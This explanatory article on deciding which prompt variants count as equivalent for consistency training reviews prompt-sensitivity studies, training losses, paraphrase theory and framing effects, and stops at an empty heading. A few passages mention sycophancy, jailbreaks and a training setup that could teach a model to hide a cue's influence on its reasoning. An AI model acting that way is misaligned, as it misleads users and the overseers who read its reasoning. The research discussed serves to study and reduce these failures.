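# Deciding which prompt variants should count as equivalent for invariance training

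## How invariance training uses pairs of prompts

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to respond to. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" ask for the same thing, and changing the layout or adding a polite sentence in front would not change the request. Changed versions like these are called prompt variants. Invariance training, which many papers call consistency training, teaches a model to respond alike to several variants of a prompt. Someone must first decide which variants should get the same response. That decision is easy for the two questions about France but hard for many other pairs, and a model trained on a badly chosen pair learns to ignore information it should have used.

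### Prompt sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's answers to change when the wording or layout of a prompt changes but the request does not. A user who gets a right answer cannot tell whether a colleague who words the question differently will get it too. Prompt sensitivity also makes models harder to compare, because benchmarks, the question sets developers use for this, usually include only one wording of each question.

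In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on six benchmarks with more than twenty models. They had a language model reword each question and kept only the rewordings that other models judged equivalent to the original. Human annotators agreed with those judgments on 97 to 98% of the 1,072 pairs they checked. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the median model got 55% of the questions right under some wordings and wrong under others. The share was 37% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 20 to 24% on two mathematics sets and a test of tool use.

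Models also vary when they get the same wording twice, since they usually pick their words partly at random. To separate this randomness from the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Different wordings produced more disagreement than repeated samples in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of this variation doesn't show up in average accuracy. In an earlier paper, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues found that rewording typically changed a model's overall accuracy by 5 points or less, while up to 23% of individual questions switched between right and wrong.

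In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and odd spacing lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points, and GPT-5 in its minimal thinking mode lost the most. But most of the models in these tests are small or have since been overtaken, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for the best systems of late 2026.

Part of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. Many earlier studies searched the response for a set pattern or compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer option, so a right answer in an unexpected form could count as wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks under 12 templates. A template is the fixed text around a question, including the instruction, the option labels and the requested format. They compared the earlier scoring methods with a model judge, a language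 model that decides whether a response matches the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's score under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the same order every time, rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, where the older scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

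This is strong evidence against the biggest published swings, but it doesn't explain away the flips on individual questions. Average accuracy stays the same if a template makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, and rigid scoring can't explain the 55% on TruthfulQA because several model judges did the grading. For the human check in *Flaw or Artifact?*, annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was identical across the templates for 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues take that as a sign of robustness, but on the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right.

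### One training step

Users can work around a model's sensitivity to wording by searching for a prompt that works well, or by asking in several wordings and combining the answers. Sadrieh (2026) points out in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that they must repeat this work for every new task or prompt, and that the model stays as sensitive as before. Invariance training instead changes the model itself to make it less sensitive.

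In outline, the trainer takes a prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", makes a variant, such as "Which city is France's capital?", and runs the model on both. Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Lyon 0.1 after the original wording, but 0.6 and 0.4 after the variant. A formula turns the gap between these outputs into a single number, the loss. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. After many steps on many prompts, the gaps shrink.

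Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general loss in a form equivalent to this:

L(θ) = E[ d( f(x, τ₁; θ), f(x, τ₂; θ) ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and x for a prompt. τ₁ and τ₂ are two treatments of x. They might be two rewordings, or one might leave x unchanged while the other adds a sentence. They can also be two ways of sampling an answer, which matters less here. The function f picks out what the trainer wants to compare, which can be the words of the response, the probabilities behind them, or the model's internal states. The distance d is zero when the two results are the same and grows as they diverge. E is the average over the prompts and treatments the trainer draws.

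On its own, this loss can be minimized by a useless model, since one that answers "Paris" to every prompt has a loss of zero. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models on the relations between their answers, therefore combines the consistency term with an ordinary objective, such as reproducing known good answers or staying close to a reference model.

### Four ways to apply it

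The simplest method pairs several phrasings of each instruction with the same correct response and trains the model with the usual loss for predicting that response. The loss doesn't compare phrasings directly, but the model's answers to them become more alike because each is trained toward the same response. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) gave early evidence that this works. Training on one prompt per dataset improved a model's performance on new tasks but did not reliably reduce the spread of its scores across wordings. Training on more prompts per dataset improved performance further and reduced the spread. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) draws a phrasing at random from a large pool, trains on it for a fixed number of steps, and then draws another. On phrasings kept out of training, Llama 3 8B trained this way averaged 87.6% over five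 test sets, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across phrasings. The same model trained on a single human-written prompt averaged 81.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

Other methods penalise differences between output distributions, which are the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, did this for voice assistants, where the model has to turn "wake me up at five am this week" into a command to set an alarm with a time and a date. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for two distributions p and q with average m is ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p·log(p/m) over all tokens. In the example of Paris and Lyon, it is about 0.063 with natural logarithms. Qiang and colleagues average the divergence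 over the tokens of the response; for paraphrases, where lengths can differ, they average the distributions before comparing them. The full loss is λ₁C + λ₂P + λ₃J, where C and P are the ordinary losses on the original and the changed request, J is the divergence, and the λs are weights the trainer sets. This training recovered on average 59% of the accuracy lost to changed wordings in recognising the command, and 69% of the accuracy lost in filling in its details.

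Bias-augmented consistency training uses prompts containing a cue that might sway the model, such as a user's remark that he likes answer A. The prompt without the cue is the clean prompt, and the same prompt with the cue added is the wrapped prompt. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which the model first answers the clean prompt, reasoning included. The trainer stores this response, y, and then fine-tunes the model to produce it when given the wrapped prompt. The loss is −log p(y | wrapped prompt; θ), which is small when the model assigns y a high probability despite the cue. The trainer doesn't need to know the right answer, because the target is the model's own earlier response. Chua and colleagues point the cue at a randomly chosen option, so that it is sometimes correct and the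 training doesn't teach the model to do the opposite of what the user suggests. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, insist that y come from the model being trained, because responses from an older model can reduce a newer one's abilities or carry over guidelines that the developer has since dropped.

Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, uses the same clean and wrapped prompts but compares the model's internal activations before it writes anything. At each token of the prompt, a typical model has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The trainer records these numbers on the clean prompt and then trains the model to reproduce them on the wrapped one. The loss is the average, over layers and token positions, of ‖h(wrapped; θ) − h(clean; θ₀)‖²,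 where h is the residual stream and θ₀ the weights before training. The software blocks gradients through the clean side, so it stays a fixed target. When Irpan and colleagues applied the loss at every position, training went wrong, so they restricted it to the longest stretch of matching text at the end of both prompts. That stretch covers the whole question if the cue comes before it, but almost nothing if the cue comes last.

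Some newer methods fall outside these four. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) match only how often the model shows one chosen behaviour with and without the cue. If the model picks the suggested option in 40% of samples with the cue and 5% without it, they reward responses that move the 40% toward 5%, and they don't constrain the rest of the text. They worry that training the model to copy its whole response to the prompt without the cue also trains it not to mention the cue.

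Sadrieh compared a wider range of methods on four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with 48 datasets for training and 11 others for testing. Training on all the phrasings shuffled together, with no extra loss term, gave the best accuracy on three of the four models. The Jensen-Shannon penalty gave the best accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B but did poorly on the other three. On the Llama models, it made outputs more similar across the phrasings used in training, but not on new tasks. Contrastive training pulls together the internal states for different phrasings of one example and pushes apart those for different examples. It never clearly beat the simpler method of shuffling the phrasings together.

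Sadrieh's own proposal, gradient merging, compares the directions in which different phrasings would move each weight and keeps only the updates that agree with the dominant direction. In the smaller Llama model, 57% of the weights had at least two phrasings that would move them in opposite directions. The method roughly halved the variation on individual questions in the two small models, but it had no advantage in the two larger ones, where the training adjusted only a small set of added weights. These results come from one master's thesis, mostly on tasks with short answers, so the ranking of methods may well differ for bigger models or longer responses.

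### Where the judgment enters

All of these methods take the choice of prompts as given. If the model in the France example put 0.9 on Lyon after both wordings, the Jensen-Shannon term would be zero even though the answer is wrong. Africa and Mani warn in general terms against mistaking consistency for correctness. An ordinary loss on known answers can catch a consistent wrong answer, but it helps less when the prompts should not have been paired. Suppose a trainer pairs "What is the capital of Australia?" with "What is the largest city in Australia?". A model that answers Canberra and Sydney is right both times, but the consistency loss is high, and each training step on this pair pulls the two correct answers toward each other.

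Pres and colleagues state the requirement as a rule that if two inputs stand in relation R, their outputs must stand in relation S. For invariance, S means that the outputs are the same. The rule also covers equivariance, where a given change in the prompt should produce a matching change in the response. In both cases the designer has to specify R, and the rule constrains only the pairs that R includes.

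What belongs in R depends on what the model is for. Qiang and colleagues deliberately trained on oronyms, phrases that sound alike but mean different things, such as "ice cream" and "I scream". They wanted the same response to both because speech recognition may have garbled what the user said. For a chatbot that reads typed text, training on the same pair would usually be a mistake. Sadrieh had to go through the templates by hand before training and remove those that changed the task, for example by turning sentence completion into topic classification. When choosing pairs, people have to decide whether two prompts should get the same response, because the formula for the consistency loss is the same either way.

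## What it means for two prompts to be equivalent

Researchers who call two prompts equivalent may mean that the prompts share a topic, state the same facts, set the same task, or call for the same responses. Different pairs qualify under each standard, and a trainer who uses a loose one will pair prompts that need different answers.

### Four standards

Under the loosest standard, two prompts are equivalent if their topics are similar. "How do I open a savings account?" and "How do I close a savings account?" meet this standard and differ by only one word, but instructions for opening an account don't help someone who wants to close one.

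A stricter standard is having the same truth conditions, which means being true in exactly the same circumstances. Questions and instructions are neither true nor false, so this standard must be adapted for prompts. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* describes two traditional accounts of what questions mean. Answer-set theories identify a question with the statements that count as basic answers to it. Partition theories group all possible situations by the question's true and complete answer in each. In a partition theory, "Is the shop open on Sunday?" and "Is the shop closed on Sunday?" mean the same thing, because both separate the situations where the shop is open from those where it is closed.

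Prompts can have the same truth conditions and still set different tasks. "5 is a prime number" and "The square root of 2 is irrational" are both true in every possible circumstance, so they have the same truth conditions. But a proof that 5 is prime does not prove that the square root of 2 is irrational. Philosophers call a concept hyperintensional if it distinguishes between claims that are true in all the same possible worlds (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hyperintensionality*, 2021).

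*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) examines how to tell whether a statement written in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, makes the same claim as a trusted reference. Proving that each statement implies the other is too weak a test, because any two statements that can be proved separately will pass. With two of the four prompts tried, a language model proved both directions for about two in five of the pairs that were not equivalent. Lean's built-in notion of equality is too strict. It treats 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same statement, but not x + y = z and y + x = z.

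Two prompts set the same task if they ask for the same kind of work on the same material. "Explain how vaccines work" and "Explain how vaccines work to a six-year-old" set the same task. The strictest standard of equivalence requires two prompts to have the same acceptable responses. A prompt's acceptable responses are all those that would serve the person who wrote it, judged for a stated purpose. The vaccine prompts fail this standard because a page of immunology would suit only an adult. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" meet it in ordinary use.

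The standards don't nest perfectly. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, used a task in which a model reads about a scene and decides whether a new sentence makes a guess about it more or less likely. In one scene a man stands at a grocery store checkout, and the guess is that he is smiling. "The man got a discount" and "The man saved 10% with a coupon" both make the guess more likely, so the right answer is the same, even though the first sentence can be true when the second is false. Srikanth and her co-authors call this a label-preserving paraphrase, which must keep the right answer, contradict nothing in the context and fit the situation the original describes. If the task were to say how much the man saved, the two sentences would no longer be interchangeable.

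Invariance training acts on responses, so for this purpose two prompts should count as equivalent when the same responses are acceptable for both. The looser standards are useful mainly for finding candidate pairs, which someone then has to check.

### Why most paraphrases are approximate

Paraphrases are obvious candidates for equivalent prompts, but linguists rarely expect a paraphrase to mean exactly the same thing as the original. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, contrast the strict view from logic, which requires identical meaning, with the looser view common in linguistics. They quote the linguist E. V. Clark, who holds that "Every two forms (in language) contrast in meaning." They use the term quasi-paraphrases for sentences that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. They count "their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students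 each" as quasi-paraphrases, even though "cram in" is a complaint, and they also accept a version in which the buses only "might accommodate" 40.

Bhagat and Hovy list 25 kinds of change that produce quasi-paraphrases. Some, such as leaving out repeated words, preserve the meaning almost exactly. Others change it considerably, and one of their examples pairs "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" with "Google bought YouTube". If these had been asked as questions during the talks, they would have had different answers.

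For each kind of change, they altered ten sentences and had two annotators judge whether the results were approximate paraphrases. For changes that rely on outside knowledge, they sampled existing pairs instead. The annotators accepted 95% of synonym substitutions, 85% of changes between active and passive voice, and 70% of changes of tense. They accepted only 30% of swaps between a device and the person operating it, as in "the pilot took off" and "the plane took off". Each percentage is based on 20 judgments, so small differences between kinds mean little. Agreement between the annotators was 0.66 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Because the annotators were judging approximate paraphrase, even the 95% overstates how often synonym substitution would work for a trainer who needs two prompts to have the same acceptable responses.

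Even under stricter definitions, equivalence can depend on context. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language that carry the same meaning, then gives pairs that qualify only in some settings. "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" unless it was a sports club. He calls "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" approximately equivalent in many settings, since "my" makes it easy to tell which animal the speaker means. If the owner adds that the dog has eaten chocolate and asks what to do, the breed matters because the danger depends on the dog's weight.

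### Comparing sets of acceptable responses

Invariance training assumes that two equivalent prompts, x and y, have the same set of acceptable responses. This can be written as A(x) = A(y), where A(x) is the set of acceptable responses to x. For example, "Suggest a dish for dinner" and "What dish could I make for dinner?" meet this condition because the same suggestions answer both.

If y is "Suggest a vegetarian dish for dinner", every acceptable response to y is also acceptable for x, but many responses to x would be wrong for y. This inclusion, A(y) ⊂ A(x), makes y a one-way variant of x. If the trainer uses the model's response to x as the target for y, the target may contain meat, as beef stew does. A response to y is always acceptable for x, but training on many such pairs could narrow what the model suggests to people who eat everything.

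Two prompts overlap when some responses suit both, some suit only the first, and some suit only the second. For example, a request for a vegetarian dish overlaps with a request for a quick dish, because an omelette suits both, a slow lentil stew suits only the first, and a fried pork chop suits only the second. Prompts with no acceptable response in common, like the two about savings accounts, don't overlap.

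The acceptable responses to a more detailed prompt aren't always a subset of those to the original. Adding "vegetarian" restricts the response, so it can only remove options. But adding "chihuahua" gives a fact about the situation, which can make a new response right, such as a warning that a small amount of chocolate is dangerous for this dog.

Equivalent prompts also don't have to produce identical responses. If someone asks twice for a dinner idea, risotto the first time and curry the second are both fine, so a loss that requires the same dish is stricter than the user needs.

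### How small edits add up

Having the same acceptable responses is an equivalence relation. Every prompt has the same acceptable responses as itself, if A(x) = A(y) then A(y) = A(x), and if A(x) = A(y) and A(y) = A(z) then A(x) = A(z). The relation therefore sorts prompts into groups that don't overlap, and a trainer can pair any prompt with any other in its group. In *FormInv*, a method for testing whether models answer reworded mathematics questions consistently, Thomas and Thomas (2026) write the group containing x as [x] = {x′ : x′ ~ x}, where ~ means "is equivalent to".

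Overlap is not transitive. A vegetarian dish overlaps with a quick dish, and a quick dish overlaps with a chicken dish, but no dish is both vegetarian and chicken. A trainer who rewrites a prompt, then rewrites the rewrite, can therefore end up far from the start without ever making a large change:

1. Check this email for spelling mistakes.
2. Check this email for mistakes.
3. Correct this email.
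4. Improve this email.
5. Rewrite this email so that it reads better.
6. Write me a better email than this one.

Each prompt shares some acceptable responses with the next. But someone who asked for a spelling check wouldn't want a new email, and fixing a few commas would do little for someone who asked for one.

The risk of changing a prompt's meaning builds up quickly over a chain of rewordings. Suppose each rewording has a 95% chance of preserving the meaning, the rate Bhagat and Hovy's annotators gave for synonyms, and the steps are independent. The chance that all ten steps in a chain preserve it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At the 70% rate for changes of tense, it is about 3%. To keep a ten-step chain at 95%, each step would need about a 99.5% chance of preserving the meaning. If the trainer instead makes ten variants directly from the original, any two are only two steps apart, and at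 the 95% rate the chance that both steps preserve the meaning is about 90%.

Real chains need not follow this formula, because errors can cluster in difficult sentences and a later step can undo an earlier one. Two studies of repeated paraphrasing by language models reached different results. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents under instructions to keep the full meaning. Similarity to the original in wording and meaning fell rapidly. It fell most slowly in chains run by Llama alone and fastest when Llama, Mistral and Gemma took part in the same chain. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), most models lost some similarity at the first paraphrase and then stayed about as close to the original. Similarity also rose and fell slightly in a two-step cycle, and models with a stronger cycle stayed closer to the original,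 since a model that alternates between a few phrasings has less chance to drift.

Both studies measured similarity, which is weaker evidence of equivalence than a judgment about acceptable responses. Changing "open" to "close" in the question about the savings account would leave most of the wording intact but call for a different response. The studies are good evidence that drift depends on the model and the setup, but a trainer can't use them to determine how many steps are safe.

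A chain of rewrites preserves meaning if every step preserves it exactly. Li and colleagues define equivalence between mathematical statements using four kinds of step: rearranging the logic, rewriting part of a statement using an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from Lean's library, adding a variable or filling one in, and weakening the claim. Rearranging and rewriting are reversible. Filling in a variable may not be, since "the square of every real number is at least zero" leads to "the square of 3 is at least zero", which says much less. Li and colleagues therefore call statements P and Q equivalent only if one chain leads from P to Q and another leads back, and they prove that this is an equivalence relation. Ordinary prompts have no comparable library of proved rules, but checking both directions is still useful because it would catch the step from "a dish" to "a vegetarian dish".

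### Why equivalence depends on the task

Software testers have had to write down which changes should alter a program's output. In metamorphic testing, a tester runs a program on related inputs and checks how the outputs relate to each other, which makes an answer key unnecessary. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated such expectations for language software, and drew from them a catalogue of 191 relations covering 24 tasks. Most entries say that the output should stay the same, and the next most common expectation is that it should differ. The expectation for one kind of edit can change with the task:

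| Edit to the input | Task | Expected effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Change the tense | Question answering | Different answer |
| Change the tense | Sentiment analysis | Same sentiment |
| Change the capitalisation of the question | Question answering | Same answer |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | Sentiment analysis | Stronger sentiment |
| Swap two entities in a symmetrical relation | Relation extraction | Same relation |
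| Swap two entities in an asymmetrical relation | Relation extraction | Opposite relation |

Sentiment analysis rates how positive or negative a text is, and relation extraction identifies how two entities in a text are connected. The entries on tense make sense because "Who is the president of France?" and "Who was the president of France?" refer to different people, while "I love this film" and "I loved this film" are about equally positive. Capitals matter to sentiment because people use them for emphasis, as in "a TERRIBLE film". Yet the catalogue also lists reversing the case of every letter as preserving sentiment, although this puts most of an ordinary sentence in capitals. Perhaps capitals only emphasise a word when the words around it are in lower case.

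These entries record what researchers expected for particular tasks, and they can conflict. In their own experiments, Cho and colleagues treated a change of tense as harmless in question answering with a passage, which is the opposite of the table's entry. They tested that change on this task and two others, and about 10% of all the tests broke the expected relation. Treating the change as harmless is reasonable when a passage about a finished event fixes the answer, because "When did the battle begin?" and "When does the battle begin?" are then answered by the same sentence.

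The catalogue also lists replacing a name with an alias as harmless in question answering. This usually works, but it fails for questions about what people know or believe. Superman is Clark Kent, but if Lois Lane doesn't know that, "Does Lois Lane know that Superman can fly?" and "Does Lois Lane know that Clark Kent can fly?" have different answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* treats cases like this as a long-standing puzzle. Philosophers still disagree about how to explain them, but a trainer only needs to recognise that the two questions shouldn't be treated as equivalent.

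### Invariance and equivariance

Almost all of the 191 relations in the catalogue fit the rule from Pres and colleagues that a relation R between inputs requires a relation S between outputs. Writing f(x) for the model's output on x, the rule for two inputs is:

R(x₁, x₂) ⇒ S(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Pres and colleagues turn the rule into a score that is −1 if R holds and S fails, and 0 otherwise. If a trainer wrongly leaves a pair out of R, the pair always scores 0 and the model merely misses some useful training, but if the trainer wrongly includes a pair, the score penalises correct answers.

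Let g be an edit to the prompt, such as a rewording. Invariance means f(g(x)) = f(x), while equivariance means f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the output. If g changes "Write a reminder for my 9 am meeting" to say 10 am, then g′ changes only the time in the reminder.

Whether a pair of prompts calls for invariance or equivariance can depend on the form of the response. "It's open from ten to four" answers both "Is the shop open on Sunday?" and "Is the shop closed on Sunday?", so the pair calls for invariance when the model responds in full sentences. If the user wants only yes or no, the same pair calls for equivariance, and the transformation of the response, g′, swaps "yes" and "no".

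Relation extraction shows why a trainer should separate variants that preserve the correct answer from variants that change it. If Ana is married to Ben, swapping the names doesn't change the relation. If Ana is Ben's mother, the swap should turn "mother" into "child". Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old models. Swapping the entities broke the expected relation in 6% of the symmetrical cases and 80% of the asymmetrical ones. Metamorphic tests produce many false alarms, but Cho and colleagues list the asymmetrical swap among the tests that produce few. A model that ignored the order of the names would pass every symmetrical case and fail every asymmetrical one, so training only on symmetrical pairs would reward ignoring the order.

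S can also put the outputs in an order without specifying how far apart they should be. For example, writing a sentence in capitals should make its sentiment stronger, but by no set amount. S has to be chosen as carefully as R. For factual consistency, Pres and colleagues propose that contradictory inputs should get contradictory outputs. This rule fails for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia", which contradict each other but are both false, so a model that correctly answers "false" twice would break it. The right S here is that the model must not call both statements true.

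Even "the same output" needs a definition. Cho and colleagues note that a task with fixed labels can require an exact match, while free-form answers need a comparison of meaning. They used software to score how similar two texts were, and required a score of at least 0.8 when a relation called for the same answer. When it called for a different answer, they set an upper limit of 0.4.

### When equivalence rests on a convention

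Even in mathematics, whether two prompts are equivalent can depend on what people have agreed a symbol means. Thomas and Thomas give the example of "Is it true that √x ≥ 0 for every real number x?" and "For any real x, is 0 ≤ √x?", which they call equivalent under Lean's conventions for real numbers. In school mathematics, a negative number has no real square root, so a student could fairly object that the claim makes no sense for x = −4. Lean's mathematics library, mathlib, defines the square root of every negative number as zero (see its documentation page *Square root of a real number*), so the answer to both questions is yes.

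This pair can be treated as equivalent under either convention, because turning an inequality around doesn't change its meaning. But the convention determines which answer is correct. Thomas and Thomas told models in the system prompt to judge "strictly based on mathematical correctness" and did not mention Lean, so a model that followed the school convention could lose marks for a defensible answer.

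Whether other pairs are equivalent depends on the mathematical convention. "For which real numbers is √x = 0?" and "Which real number equals zero?" have the same answer in school mathematics. In Lean, the first question has infinitely many answers, because the square root of every negative number is defined as zero. A trainer who wants to pair these prompts has to decide which convention the model should follow, and can remove the ambiguity by stating it in both prompts.

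## When a rewording keeps the facts but conveys something else

A trainer can settle what √x means by writing the convention into both prompts. Ordinary wording is harder to control. Readers draw conclusions from phrasing as well as literal meaning, so two prompts can state the same facts and still call for different responses.

### Implicature, presupposition, emphasis and tone

Implicature is the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker suggests without literally saying it. On his account, listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful, which includes giving enough information, staying relevant and telling things in a sensible order. They then fill in whatever makes that assumption hold. Take these two prompts:

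- "I took the tablet and got a headache. Should I take another?"
- "I got a headache and took the tablet. Should I take another?"

In logic, "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", so the prompts state the same two facts. But readers expect a writer to tell events in the order they happened. The user who took the tablet and then got a headache may be having a side effect, so a good response would suggest asking a pharmacist before taking more. The user who had the headache first mainly needs to know how long to wait between doses. Either user could add "though not in that order" without contradicting himself, so the order is not part of the literal meaning.

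A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Ana has stopped smoking" and "Ana hasn't stopped smoking" both take for granted that she used to smoke. Adding "again" to the end of "Should I ask my landlord about the damp?" presupposes an earlier request, so a good response might suggest a written complaint as the next step.

Two prompts can count as equivalent even if one presupposes what the other asks. "Did Einstein fail maths at school?" and "Why did Einstein fail maths at school?" can get the same response, because he didn't fail it and both users need to hear that. If the presupposition is true, as in "Did the Titanic sink?" and "Why did the Titanic sink?", "yes" answers only the first question.

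Emphasis shows which part of a question is in doubt. Suppose a user pastes in the minutes of a meeting at which Ben approved the budget and Ana approved the hiring plan. The natural answer to "Did ANA approve the budget?" is "No, Ben did", while the natural answer to "Did Ana approve the BUDGET?" is "No, she approved the hiring plan". A response that gives both facts would serve either user, but a short one has to address the emphasized part.

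Tone conveys how the writer feels and what kind of reply they expect. "My cat passed away this morning. What do I do now?" and "Cat died this morning. Options for the body?" describe the same event, but a response that begins with condolences suits the first writer better than the second. The choice of term can also change what a prompt conveys. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) note that calling American schoolchildren whose first language isn't English "limited English proficient" or "emergent bilingual" conveys different ideas about what they can do. A teacher who asks for reading activities for "emergent bilingual" pupils probably also welcomes activities that use both languages.

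### The case for ignoring the wording

Psychologists call it a framing effect when equivalent descriptions lead people to different decisions. In the best-known example, a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Some participants read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most chose the certain option. Other participants read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most of this group chose the gamble.

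Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1986 that rational choice must obey description invariance, which means that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* quotes them as calling this rule "so basic" that theorists usually assume it without stating it. Participants in the disease experiment broke it, as do people who rate beef labeled "75% lean" more highly than beef labeled "25% fat". If the rule is right and "equivalent" means logically equivalent, a trainer can safely pair any two prompts that must be true or false together.

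### Sher and McKenzie's reply

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie replied in 2006 that logical equivalence is too weak a condition. They proposed information equivalence instead, which requires that a reader can infer nothing relevant from the writer's choice between the two wordings.

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that a reader can learn different things from two logically equivalent statements, A and B, even though anything that follows from one also follows from the other. The reader learns that somebody said "A", which is not equivalent to somebody having said "B". Since people don't pick their words at random, the choice can be evidence about what they know or think.

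The first experiments on this point used cups of water. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson ran on paper in 2003, using a 4-ounce measuring cup with water at the 2-ounce line. Participants more often called the cup "half empty" if it had been full before than if it had been empty. Other participants accurately inferred the cup's earlier state from the description. McKenzie and Nelson found the same pattern for medical treatments, where people were more likely to give the mortality rate when it was higher than the comparison figure.

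Sher and McKenzie then repeated the test with real glasses. Each participant started with one full glass and one empty glass and poured water from one into the other. Some were asked to place "a half-full cup" on a marked square, and others "a half-empty cup". Either glass now fitted either description, but participants asked for a half-empty cup chose the glass that had started full more often than those asked for a half-full one. Participants' answers to a questionnaire showed that they hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment.

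In a study of how people choose their wording, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. The die had one black side and five white sides for one group, and the reverse for the other. When black came up three times out of six, 83% of the people with one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

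A writer's choice of wording depends on more than expectation. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman, 2021) examines a preference for naming the larger part or the part that has grown, in choices such as whether to report an exam's pass rate or its fail rate. If most writers say "85% survival" simply because 85 is the bigger number, a reader can infer little from that wording and more from the less usual "15% mortality".

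Attitudes also affect the choice of wording. Sher and McKenzie described a research team to participants as either brilliant or hopeless, with the same number of successful projects in both cases. Participants were more likely to report the brilliant team's record as successes than as failures. Earlier research had found that people playing managers gave a team a bigger budget when its record was described as 30 successes out of 50 projects than when it was described as 20 failures out of 50. If managers learn from experience that people describe good teams by their successes, the bigger budget is a reasonable response to the wording.

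### How much a wording should change the answer

Sher and McKenzie state the argument mathematically. Let C be a fact that matters to the reader, and let "A" and "B" be the only two wordings the writer might use. If P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B"). That is, if writers use "A" more often when C is true than when it is false, then C is more likely after "A" than after "B".

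Here is an invented example. Suppose writers use the "survival" wording 80% of the time when an outcome beats expectations and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Otherwise they use the "mortality" wording. A reader who starts with even odds that the outcome beats expectations and then sees "survival" should conclude:

P(beats expectations | "survival") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

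After "mortality", the same calculation gives (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.29. The prompts "85% of patients survive. Is this a good treatment?" and "15% of patients die. Is this a good treatment?" should therefore lead the reader to somewhat different estimates. A model that warmly recommended the treatment after one wording and warned against it after the other would still be too sensitive to the wording, because a drop from 62% to 29% doesn't justify opposite recommendations.

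The calculation also gives a test for telling sound inference from error. A change of wording should affect the response only if all three of these hold:

1. Writers choose the wording more often in some circumstances than in others. If every butcher prints "lean" on every packet, the word says nothing about how this beef compares with the rest.
2. The right response depends on those circumstances. "How many of 200 patients survive?" has the answer 170 whether the prompt gives 85% survival or 15% mortality.
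3. The rest of the prompt leaves the circumstances open. If it says that 70% survive with the standard treatment, the reader doesn't need the wording to work out that 85% is better.

A writer's enthusiasm can still be apparent even when the prompt gives the standard rate. Whether the model should act on that enthusiasm is a separate decision, similar to deciding how it should treat opinions that users state outright.

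### Where the reply is weaker

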